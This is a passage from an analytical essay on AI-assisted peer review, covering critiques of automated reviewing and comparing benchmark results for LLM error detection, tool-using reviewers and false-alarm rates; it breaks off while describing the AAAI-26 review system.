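Noisy reviews give mediocre papers a chance of acceptance, so researchers submit papers that they would send elsewhere if reviews were accurate. Editors then have to overwork their best referees or recruit less able ones, which makes reviews noisier and attracts more mediocre papers. Because of this loop, an outside change such as greater career rewards for publishing in elite journals increases submissions by more than it would if review quality held steady. AI writing tools may well be another such change, although Bergstrom and Gross's model of this loop treats each paper's quality as fixed,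 so it does not cover papers that AI has improved.

The best reply is that the loop can also run in reverse. More accurate reviews discourage long-shot submissions, which leaves referees with less to do and improves their reviews further. AI reviewers could start this process, and their accuracy would not fall just because more papers arrived. But they must judge quality better than tired referees do. AI reviewers whose scores bear no relation to merit, like Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 in the ICLR test, would add noise and make the problem worse.

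Organisers can also address the problem without better models. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that each submission supply a peer reader, so that the number of readers grows with the number of papers. Each reader would spend about an hour ranking ten gists (condensed versions of papers) by merit, and three peers would then review each of the top 30% in full. At two hours per review, the full reviews would take 1,800 hours per 1,000 submissions, plus the ranking time, compared with 6,000 hours if every paper received three full reviews. AI's only role, which is optional, would be to turn back papers that are not ready for review.

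### Deciding what matters

Whether a paper contains an error is a matter of fact, at least in principle, but judging its importance partly means taking a position on what the field should pursue. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* that only a member of the field can take that position. A peer takes part in the field's disputes, cares whether a finding is true and can feel embarrassed at being wrong. Bhardwaj also thinks that authors may put less effort into improving a paper if they have only a machine to persuade. A language model has no stake in the outcome and belongs to no community, so in his view it cannot decide that a paper belongs in "our shared conversation". It also cannot answer for a bad decision, and the editor, the publisher and the vendor could each blame another.

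Part of Bhardwaj's objection is the empirical claim that language models recombine text without understanding it, which recent results in mathematics make harder to maintain. The rest is about standing. In his view, a model that judged importance perfectly would still not be a peer, just as a machine that predicted verdicts perfectly would still not be a juror. Better models would not resolve this part of the objection, but it also doesn't identify any mistake in a model's report. An editor could accept it and still treat the model's assessment as advice. Bhardwaj sees some truth in this, but he thinks the line between assistance and authorship is thin, since a referee can paste in a machine's draft with few changes.

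Hullman instead argues that nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so an automated reviewer has to rely on signals it can detect, such as preregistration or a successful replication. She expects that once those signals affect decisions, authors will focus on them and neglect what the reviewer does not measure, such as better theory. She accepts using AI to check integrity, such as by looking for plagiarism and fake citations or testing whether a paper's code reproduces its numbers. But she objects when developers go on to rank papers by such signals without explaining why the signals indicate scientific value.

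Replication illustrates her point. If test data leaked into a model's training, the model's inflated score may replicate every time, because every replication repeats the leak. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the paper described it too broadly. A reviewer that ranked papers by replication would then put the inflated score above the real improvement. A more capable model could weigh many more signals, but Hullman denies that any stable set of signals defines good science. Her example is Copernicus's model of the solar system, which was at first less accurate than the theory it eventually replaced. She concludes that "There is no non-gameable AI reviewer".

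Human referees create incentives too, and authors already write to please them, so Hullman's objection gives little reason to prefer people in principle. AI differs in practice because many journals might use the same model, which authors could consult as often as they liked before submitting. Hullman does not want to ban AI from reviewing. She asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to reveal about a paper and how it should affect the decision, so that researchers can argue about the choice openly.

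### Machines check, people decide

Many researchers settle on a division of labour in which AI takes over much of the error checking and people keep the final judgement. In a detailed version from Wei and colleagues, LLMs would check claims against the literature, look for faults in code, comment on reviewers' drafts and summarise disagreements for the area chair, who would still make the recommendation. Wei and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025 in which about 27% of reviewers revised their reports after an LLM suggested improvements.

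Wei and colleagues sometimes write as if humans should always keep the final judgement, but their reasons mostly concern present systems. They say stronger automation is not "impossible in principle" and call human final judgement the most defensible "near-term path", given current models and the current number of submissions. One reason they give for keeping a human as the senior partner is that the LLM reproduced fewer weaknesses than strengths, which would no longer hold if a later model closed the gap. But better models would not meet all their conditions for letting AI reviewers act as gatekeepers, which also include systems that outsiders can audit and stronger grounds for institutional trust.

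Other supporters differ on how long the arrangement should last. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want supervised trials of AI assistance, compared with peer review as it now works rather than with an ideal. That leaves room for AI to take on more if the trials go well. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) proposes a more lasting division of work, in which human reviewers do the substantive evaluation while models give feedback on their draft reviews and train the reviewers over the long term. Bhardwaj would keep the decision with people no matter how good the models became.

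The arrangement also depends on people continuing to use their own judgement after a machine has flagged the problems for them. Hullman cites studies in which people relied too heavily on AI advice, especially when they lacked the time or expertise to check it, as many referees do. She adds that a list of flagged problems changes what reviewers pay attention to, even if they don't accept every item. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who start from AI-written drafts may never learn to appraise a paper unaided. People could then become worse at making the final decisions left to them.

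## Whether newer models catch more errors

If the scaling argument is right, a newer model should find more errors than an older one when both review the same papers, with the same known errors and instructions, and are marked the same way. Few researchers have made this comparison. Most published scores come from tests that each used a new set of papers and whichever models were current, so it is hard to tell from them how much models have improved.

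### Three tests from 2023 to 2025

One of the first tests appeared in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers. Each gave the setting and main claims of an imaginary study and contained one deliberate error. In an example from one of their prompts, a paper claims that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes √*m* comparisons and that no method can do better. In fact, binary search, which halves the list at each step, needs only about log₂ *m*. For a million numbers, that is 20 comparisons instead of 1,000.

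Liu and Shah tried three prompts, collected three responses to each, and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses caught it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors this way, and 5 with the plainest prompt alone. Eight other models of the time, including Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMa, were given only the plainest prompt and found none. The six papers whose errors GPT-4 missed did not contain a complete proof of the false claim, so there was no faulty step to catch. GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was wrong.

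Two years later, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors in full-length papers. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. The errors come from withdrawn preprints and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers, and the original authors had acknowledged all of them. Of the 91, 37 were faulty equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures and 18 were mismatches between text, tables and figures. A model got credit only if it named the right place in the paper and a grading model matched its description to the known error.

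OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors in an average run. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and none of the other eight models exceeded 6%. Results varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and fewer than 5% of the faulty equations and proofs.

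Only 6.1% of the problems o3 reported matched an error on the list. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms because, in their case studies, they found only one genuine error missing from the list. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, points out that precision calculated this way measures agreement with the list, not the share of criticisms that are true.

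In *FLAWS* (November 2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues also used planted errors, but had models write them. They took papers accepted at ICML 2025 and told Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 to rewrite passages to undermine one of a paper's main claims. They then asked a fresh copy of the same model to find each error, and discarded the errors it found. After this step and some milder checks, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers with one target error each.

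Five models read these papers, and each could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by seriousness. GPT-5 found the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, the most of any model. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found it in 35.2%, while Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19.8% and 23.4%. GPT-5 led partly because it made more guesses, returning eight or nine passages on average while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned fewer than four. If only the first three guesses count, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini shrinks from 19 points to less than 4.

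### Why the scores do not form one curve

The best scores are 54% for GPT-4 in 2023, 21% for o3 in May 2025, 39% for GPT-5 in November 2025, and 71% for GPT-5.5 in the test that Litvak completed in June 2026. The tests differed too much for these scores to show that AI reviewers got worse after 2023 and then recovered. GPT-4 had nine chances to find a mistake in a short text, whereas o3 had one chance per run to find it in a whole paper with figures. Even within one test, SPOT, o3's score roughly doubles when it gets four attempts.

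The studies also marked answers differently. Xi and colleagues asked only for suspect passages, so a model could get credit for quoting the right sentence without explaining what was wrong with it. Son and colleagues required the explanation as well.

Instructions also differed between tests, and they can greatly affect how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Two open models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a normal review, and 22.2% when the prompt included one extra sentence telling them to verify the paper. A study's publication date is also an unreliable guide to the age of its models. This one appeared in August 2026, but Son and colleagues had already tested one of its two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in May 2025.

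The people who build these tests also adjust the difficulty to current models. Litvak replaced a first set that proved too easy, and Xi and colleagues discarded any errors that the model used to plant them could find. This is good practice, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. But if every new test is set near the limit of what models can do at the time, the best scores could stay at around 50% for years while the models steadily improve.

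Scores for a single model also vary widely between tests. GPT-5 found 39% of the errors in FLAWS and 51% of those that Tu and colleagues planted. In a test across eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors with a single prompt. With the more detailed of two prompts from Zubeldia and colleagues, it found 61% in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. So a 20-point difference between models on different tests doesn't necessarily mean that one model is better.

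Running new models on an old test should avoid this difficulty. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) did this with the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors from one prompt and 89.7% inside Google's reviewing scaffold. The researchers list these results next to o3's 21.1% and call the difference a significant leap, which they attribute partly to newer models and partly to their own more lenient marking.

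The improvement is smaller than the 34-point difference in scores suggests, because o3's 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures it never found. On the 48 errors that a reader could detect without the figures, o3 averaged 34.6% per run, which cuts the difference to about 21 points even before any allowance for the marking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on only 29 errors, so the 95% interval around its score runs from roughly 38% to 72%. Its training data may also include some of the retraction notices, since the model dates from early 2026. It is probably better than o3 at checking proofs, but this retest can't establish by how much.

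Memorization would be an even worse problem if the oldest test were reused, because *ReviewerGPT?* prints the test's 13 papers together with their errors. Liu and Shah offered the papers as a test for future models on the assumption that those models had not been trained on *ReviewerGPT?* itself.

### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak's benchmark tests the scaling argument more directly, because he gave the same set of errors to successive models from the same companies. He drew on a list of 62 types of error in experimental psychology, ranging from wrong statistics to unsupported causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of ten open-access papers. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that meta-analysis requires, and in another he deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. A model then judged whether any comment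 in a review precisely matched a planted error.

He ran the first models on 19–21 March 2026 and the rest on 24–25 June. The table gives his results, with the total number of comments each system made on the ten papers.

| System | Month of run (2026) | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
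| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine | June | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | June | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
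| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Cost is a minor obstacle for the general models. For about $6,900, GPT-5.5 could write a report on each of the 22,977 papers that AAAI-26 fully reviewed, assuming papers of similar length. Refine costs $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

Together, the general models caught 91 of the 100 errors, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Litvak also ran the general models three times, but the repeat runs caught no further errors. Most of the errors that any one model missed were therefore caught by a different model of the same period. This is encouraging for the scaling argument, since it suggests that catching those errors doesn't require new abilities. But the systems in the table made over 3,600 comments, or more than 360 per paper, and an editor who wanted the pooled result would have to sort through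 them, many of them presumably duplicates.

None of the systems caught the remaining seven errors, all of them omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement about preregistration and its assurance that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. He thinks a careful referee would have asked whether there were unreported measures, but none of the systems' reviews included that question.

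Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper and Opus 4.8 about 23, so some of the difference between them may come from how readily each model reports a problem rather than how well it reads the paper. This could also explain some of the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, since the newer model made 83 fewer comments.

Litvak did not measure false positives. When run without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments, and more than 600 of them probably had nothing to do with a planted error. Some of these may have been correct, because the original papers had their own flaws, and others may have been worthless. The benchmark can show that a newer model catches more planted errors, but not whether it also raises more false alarms.

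### How much of the difference could be chance

The headline improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from 60 errors to 71, is not clearly beyond chance. Suppose that the 100 errors are a random sample of those Litvak might have planted, and treat the two runs as independent. If two systems find shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n* errors each, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

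With shares of 0.71 and 0.60 and *n* = 100, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed 11-point difference, from roughly −2 to 24 points. On this calculation, GPT-5.5 could be slightly worse than its predecessor or much better.

The 71 and the 60 also come from different settings, since GPT-5.5 had high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 had none. With high effort for both, the scores are 71 and 56, a gain of 15 points with an interval of about 2 to 28. With no reasoning for either, they are 66 and 60, a gain of 6 points with an interval of about −7 to 19. Only the first interval excludes zero, so reporting just one of these matched comparisons would be misleading.

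The apparent decline in Anthropic's models is just as uncertain. Opus 4.6 caught 59 errors and Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the interval for the change runs from about −21 to 7. The settings may differ here too, because Litvak labels the Opus 4.8 score as extended thinking but doesn't label the Opus 4.6 score that way.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both models faced the same 100 errors. Some errors are easy for every model and some are hard for every model, and neither sort helps to decide which model is better. A paired comparison looks only at the errors on which the two disagree. If the newer model alone catches *b* errors and the older model alone catches *c*, the difference in detection rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

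√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

Suppose GPT-5.5 caught 13 errors that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 caught 2 that GPT-5.5 missed. The difference would still be 11 points, but the interval would narrow to about 4 to 18, which would be good evidence of improvement. The published totals also fit counts of 28 and 17, which would leave the interval as wide as before. Anyone can find out the true counts, because Litvak has released the errors and every model's output.

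Ten errors in the same paper may not be independent, since a model that misunderstands the study could miss several of them together. Zubeldia and colleagues account for this by resampling whole papers. They repeatedly draw a new set of papers at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between two reviewers on each set. They call the difference significant if its sign reverses in fewer than 5% of these sets. Litvak's data covers only ten papers, so the same calculation would be rough, but it would reflect the uncertainty better than treating the 100 errors as unrelated.

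The other precaution is to mark all the stored reviews again with one version of the marking program. Litvak scored each review with the program as it stood at the time of the run. If he changed it between March and June, part of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could come from the change, and no statistical test on the scores would reveal this.

### Other comparisons on a fixed test

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compares stronger and weaker models of about the same date. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and gave six models the same prompt with reasoning switched off. On the 24 papers that all six models read, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors (95% interval 52% to 67%) and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3% (49% to 60%). Four cheaper models found between 15% and 31%. The two frontier models' intervals lie well above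 those of the cheaper models, so general capability helps.

But it does not explain everything. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three frontier models the same prompt, and their scores spanned about 50 points, far more than the difference between any two successive models in Litvak's table. A journal that replaced its model with a newer one from another company could easily end up with a worse reviewer.

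*Dude* (2026) directly compares a model with its successor on a narrower task, finding places where a paper's description of its method does not match its code. On the same set of mismatches, most of the methods tested did better with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. A single call to GPT-5.5 found 64% of the mismatches, and about 94% of those it reported were real. Referees seldom compare a paper with its code, so the result bears on only a small part of reviewing. Still, GPT-5.5 did somewhat better than GPT-5.4 both on this task and on Litvak's psychology papers, which makes a real gain more likely than either result would alone.

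### The models of late 2026

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out in September 2026. Only one published benchmark seems to have tested Astra as a reviewer. It covers 717 issues in 200 mathematics papers and is part of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Astra found 77.4% of the issues but got only 42.0% exactly right. Eleven models together found 90.0%.

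The lower of Astra's two figures matters to authors, who may not be able to act on a criticism that is only partly right. Frontier models have made some of their most striking gains in mathematics, so 77.4% may overstate how well Astra would review a clinical trial. That figure is also not evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5.5 was on the psychology papers, because the papers and the marking are different.

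There is little evidence on Opus 5.5 beyond anecdote. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve independent rounds of checks, using Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, found no error in the draft. OSVerify, a checking tool running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. One case is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and case studies of a tool usually feature its successes. But since an older model found the error with a different procedure, the newer models probably did not miss it for lack of ability.

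No one seems to have published a test of Astra or Opus 5.5 on the same planted errors used to test models from 2025 and early 2026. Litvak's errors are available for such a test, but later models may have been trained on them. Someone could plant errors in new papers instead, but they would have to run the older models on those papers too, which will become impossible once companies withdraw those models.

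### Planted and natural errors

Even a perfect comparison on planted errors would not establish how much better a new model is at reviewing real papers. Litvak considers this the most important limitation of his benchmark, and gives two reasons. The errors he planted may not resemble those researchers make. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, so the types that AI reviewers handle worst could also be the most frequent.

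An invented example shows how much the mix matters. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90% of visible errors, such as a wrong number or a false statement, and 20% of omissions. If omissions make up a share *w* of all errors, its overall detection rate is

(1 − *w*) × 90% + *w* × 20%.

The reviewer finds 76% of all errors when omissions are a fifth of them, but only 48% when omissions are three fifths, even though its abilities are the same. A model that found every visible error but was no better at omissions would raise the overall rate to only 84% in the first case and 52% in the second. A model that improved only on omissions, finding 40% of them rather than 20%, would gain 4 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

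Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories on his list. That is a reasonable design, but it means GPT-5.5's score of 71 is an average over his list, not an estimate of what the model would catch in a typical psychology paper. Testers also choose how serious the errors are. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type, and almost every system did better on average as the errors became more blatant. The same reviewers would have scored lower on a test with more typing slips and fewer contradictions.

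Collecting real errors does not solve the problem, because a collection can include only errors that someone has noticed. Son and colleagues also removed some duplicated figures from the candidates for SPOT, because there were so many that they would have dominated the benchmark. They kept only errors that a reader could identify from the paper itself, and only reports that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table. An omission often has no such location. SPOT has only two errors in its experimental set-up category, which covers missing controls and misreported protocols, but this count is weak evidence of how often researchers leave out something important.

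Using models to plant errors can also bias scores in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the model planting errors and the models reviewing papers may use similar criteria for what counts as an error. Detection rates would then overstate how well the reviewing models catch the errors that human experts care about. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not to be errors. A few of the "misses" in such a test may therefore be cases where the reviewer was right not to flag anything.

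The filter in FLAWS has the opposite effect, since it removes errors that the planting model could find. The remaining errors resemble those in a manuscript that its author has already checked with a model. GPT-5 still found 30.9% of the errors it had planted that survived the filter. Some of that success may come from the final marking, which was more lenient than the filter's. If the rest is real, a second reading by the same model can catch errors that the first one missed.

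Ideally, researchers would have experts record all the errors in a random sample of papers and weight each category by its frequency. This would be slow and expensive. As a shortcut, Litvak considers running the best AI reviewers on real papers, counting the errors they report in each category, and dividing by the detection rate for that category. If reviewers find 10% of planted errors of some type and report 6 such errors in a sample of real papers, the estimate is 60. He acknowledges that the method fails for types of error that no system can find, because there are no detections to scale up.

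The estimate has two other weaknesses. It applies the detection rate for planted errors to natural ones, even though it is in doubt whether the two rates are similar. It also assumes that every reported error is real. At a detection rate of 10%, each false alarm would add ten nonexistent errors to the estimate.

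## What literature search and computing tools add

An AI reviewer that works from one prompt has only the manuscript and what the model learned in training. It may flag a possible misquotation of an earlier paper, but it can't open that paper to check. It may also make mistakes when it redoes a calculation without running code. Search tools and code let it check some of this, so they might remove flaws that would remain if only the model changed.

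Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, the best-documented reviewer of this sort, and tested its April 2026 version. Its four modules work in parallel on citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues, and a final step merges their findings into one report.

### How a reviewer checks a citation

One astrophysics paper in the test cites an earlier study for the share of metal-rich stars that have a cold giant planet. The study gave 14.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues changed the figure to 16.5%, which looks just as plausible, so a reviewer has to open the study to be sure that it is wrong. Skepthical checks such a statement in three steps:

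1. Extract the claim. A model reads the paper and picks the most important statements that rely on a reference, one for every 10,000 characters of text and never more than ten.
2. Retrieve the cited paper. Other models match the citation to its entry in the reference list and then to a preprint on the arXiv server, which a program downloads.
3. Compare the two. Another model receives the statement and the cited paper, with instructions to use nothing else it may know about that work. It returns one of five verdicts: supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted or unrelated.

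A second round adds at most three more statements that look suspicious, so Skepthical checks no more than 13 per paper, and many papers contain far more cited claims than that. The method also depends on free access to the literature. Astronomers post most of their work on arXiv, but a reviewer for a medical journal would often find nothing there to download.

### How a reviewer checks a number or an equation

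Numbers are the easiest thing for a tool to check. Another astrophysics paper claims a speed-up of about 200 times, cutting a computation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. Zubeldia and colleagues changed the 4 to a 6. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780/200 is 3.9, so the altered sentence contradicts itself.

That division is easy, and most of Skepthical's procedure is for making sure it uses the right numbers. Two models from different companies each list the paper's numerical statements and quote at least eight consecutive words around each number. Skepthical keeps only the statements on both lists. A third model then reads each quoted passage, without seeing the recorded number, and reports the number it finds. If the numbers match, fixed code does the arithmetic. It has functions for eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table column adds up or whether the abstract agrees with the body.

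Equations take more work because a model first has to translate them into code. A second model compares the code with the printed equation. A computer algebra program then tests whether the equation's two sides are equal, both symbolically and at ten random values of the unknowns, and another program checks that the units match.

Suppose a paper on relativity mistakenly gives γ² = 1/√(1 − *v*²) instead of γ² = 1/(1 − *v*²), where *v* is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Computer algebra will expose the error if the paper derives the formula, because one of the steps will fail. But if the paper just states the formula and reasons correctly from it, every later step will pass. For such cases, Skepthical prompts a model to check whether the equation matches the standard form, so the check again depends on the model's memory.

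### A test with 357 planted errors

To find out what these checks add, Zubeldia and colleagues collected 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. All were at most 20 pages long and newer than the tested models' training data. A model planted errors of four types (citations, numerics, mathematics and general issues) at three levels: subtle, clear and blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one might make two percentages add up to 115. General issues ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each paper had three altered copies with four errors each, and one clean copy for counting false alarms. This made 180 errors in machine learning and 177 in astrophysics, where one paper had too few equations to alter.

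Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were single models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run with two different prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was almost 6,000 words of instructions compiled from Skepthical's prompts. Two were versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts but could execute Python, use computer algebra and download papers. The other four were Skepthical and three publicly available reviewers: OpenReviewer; the detector trained by Tu and colleagues, run in its slowest, multi-step mode; and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service from Andrew Ng's group.

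Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers also made 132 of these decisions for a single paper, without seeing the votes, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models counted an error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

The table shows the share of errors that seven of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

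| System | Citations (%) | Numerics (%) | Mathematics (%) | General issues (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 8.9 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
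| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

The Stanford service did little better than Opus 4.7 with a one-sentence prompt. The service reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, which put it at some disadvantage on the four astrophysics papers longer than that.

Skepthical's clearest advantage was in finding citation errors. None of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7% of them. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that a scaffold should require the system to check cited papers, instead of only giving it the option.

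A later breakdown by module supports this. Of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical reported, its citation module identified 11. The other ten appeared only elsewhere in the review, apparently mostly without retrieval. Ten out of 45 is 22%, about what the better single models achieved from memory, so the module's 11 errors would account for Skepthical's lead over them. But a model attributed the errors to modules in a single pass, and nobody ran Skepthical with the citation module switched off.

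Skepthical's lead disappeared in machine learning. It found 53.3% of the citation errors, against 57.8% for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 with the detailed prompt and 60.0% for Claude Code, and none of these differences was significant. Part of the reason is that more of the machine-learning errors could be caught without opening the cited paper. A reader who knew the field could have rejected the claim in 14 of the 45 cases, for instance because the author credited a famous method to the wrong work, compared with only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. But the researchers estimate that this difference explains only about a quarter of the single models' improvement between the two fields. The rest probably comes from the models' better knowledge of machine-learning papers, which suggests that retrieval helps most with literature the model doesn't already know.

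### Tools and instructions

Claude Code and plain Opus 4.7 use the same model, so comparing them at the same prompt isolates the effect of tools. With the detailed prompt, tools raised the detection of errors in astrophysics papers by 12.0 percentage points for numerics and 16.4 for mathematics. In machine learning papers, tools made no significant difference to the detection of any type of error. The machine learning papers had a median of five displayed equations, against 12 in astrophysics, so there was less to compute.

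Given the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read the paper and wrote a reply without running any checks. It found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, significantly fewer than the 36.7% that Opus 4.7 found with the same prompt and no tools. Given the detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote 21 Python scripts over the 60 astrophysics reviews and found 61.0% of the errors. It never used the computer algebra program, although the instructions encouraged it to.

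Tools explain only part of the rise from 28.8% to 61.0%. The same instructions raised Opus 4.7 without tools from 36.7% to 53.3%, so about half of the rise could come from knowing what to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues tested this with a 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error and gave a short example of each. Claude Code then found 53.1% of the errors, so three quarters of the improvement came from this short prompt. Alharbi's two models also had no tools, and their detection rate nearly doubled after one added sentence about verification.

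Both prompts included instructions to look for the same types of error that the test contained. An editor doesn't know in advance which types a manuscript has, so the gain on real papers may well be smaller.

The 471-word prompt also removes most of Skepthical's lead. GPT-5.5, given this prompt and a single call without tools, found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors, compared with 70.6% and 76.7% for Skepthical. Neither difference was significant. In astrophysics, Skepthical did better on citations and general issues, while GPT-5.5 did better on numerics and mathematics.

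Skepthical also used much more computing. A review cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, while a single model with the detailed prompt cost 55 cents on average and took about two minutes. Skepthical combined models from three companies, which could explain much of its strength on general issues, where it has no special tool. For the price of one Skepthical review, an editor could get four reviews from single models and merge them. Zubeldia and colleagues did not run an ensemble of equal cost, and they say they cannot attribute Skepthical's gains to its design alone.

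### False alarms

Litvak's benchmark did not measure false positives, but Zubeldia and colleagues counted them on the clean copies. They had a model pick out each review's definite complaints, then used code to check those about numbers, the cited papers to check those about citations, and a panel of models to check general ones. They counted a complaint as a false positive only if the check showed it was clearly wrong.

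| System | Detection, astrophysics (%) | False positives, astrophysics (%) | Detection, machine learning (%) | False positives, machine learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5 | 8.7 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9 | 17.1 | 76.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0 | 3.5 | 73.3 | 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 70.6 | 2.8 | 76.7 | 4.0 |

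Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found about the same number of errors, but in astrophysics one in six of GPT-5.5's complaints was wrong, compared with one in 36 of Skepthical's. Checking each suspicion before reporting it could easily produce that difference.

But the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false. If that module misreads an equation the same way twice, it will make a false complaint and then confirm it as correct. The false-complaint figures for every system are also likely to be too low, because complaints that are ambiguous, or true but trivial, do not count as false. The models that judged general complaints often disagreed with one another (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, against about 0.9 when they judged detections), and no human checked their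 judgments.

Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. Across the frontier systems, the checks found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Mathematical complaints made up half of all false positives in both fields. The papers were copies without planted errors, so the false proportion would presumably be lower in papers with more real mistakes, but somebody would still have to check each complaint.

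Users of a public tool have similar complaints. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewer running on Claude Opus 4.6, on the web for thirteen weeks. It produced 27,587 comments on 1,100 papers. Users voted on only 690 of them, 407 in favour and 283 against. A model sorted the rejected comments by likely reason: 39% were false positives, 17% trivial and 15% unreasonable demands for detail, while 22% were correct points that the author had dismissed. With so few votes, the ratio of likes to dislikes is a poor guide to the other comments. But the votes do suggest that wrong comments annoy authors more than missed errors do, which is natural, because an author can't see an error that the reviewer missed.

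### The AAAI-26 system

The largest use of these tools so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference, where Biswas and colleagues generated a review for every paper in less than 24 hours. Their system ran on GPT-5 and cost less than $1 per paper. In early trials with the PDF alone, GPT-5 misread equations and tables, so the system also read each paper as text with these converted to a plain format.

The system then went through five stages, each with its own prompt and the results of the stages before it:

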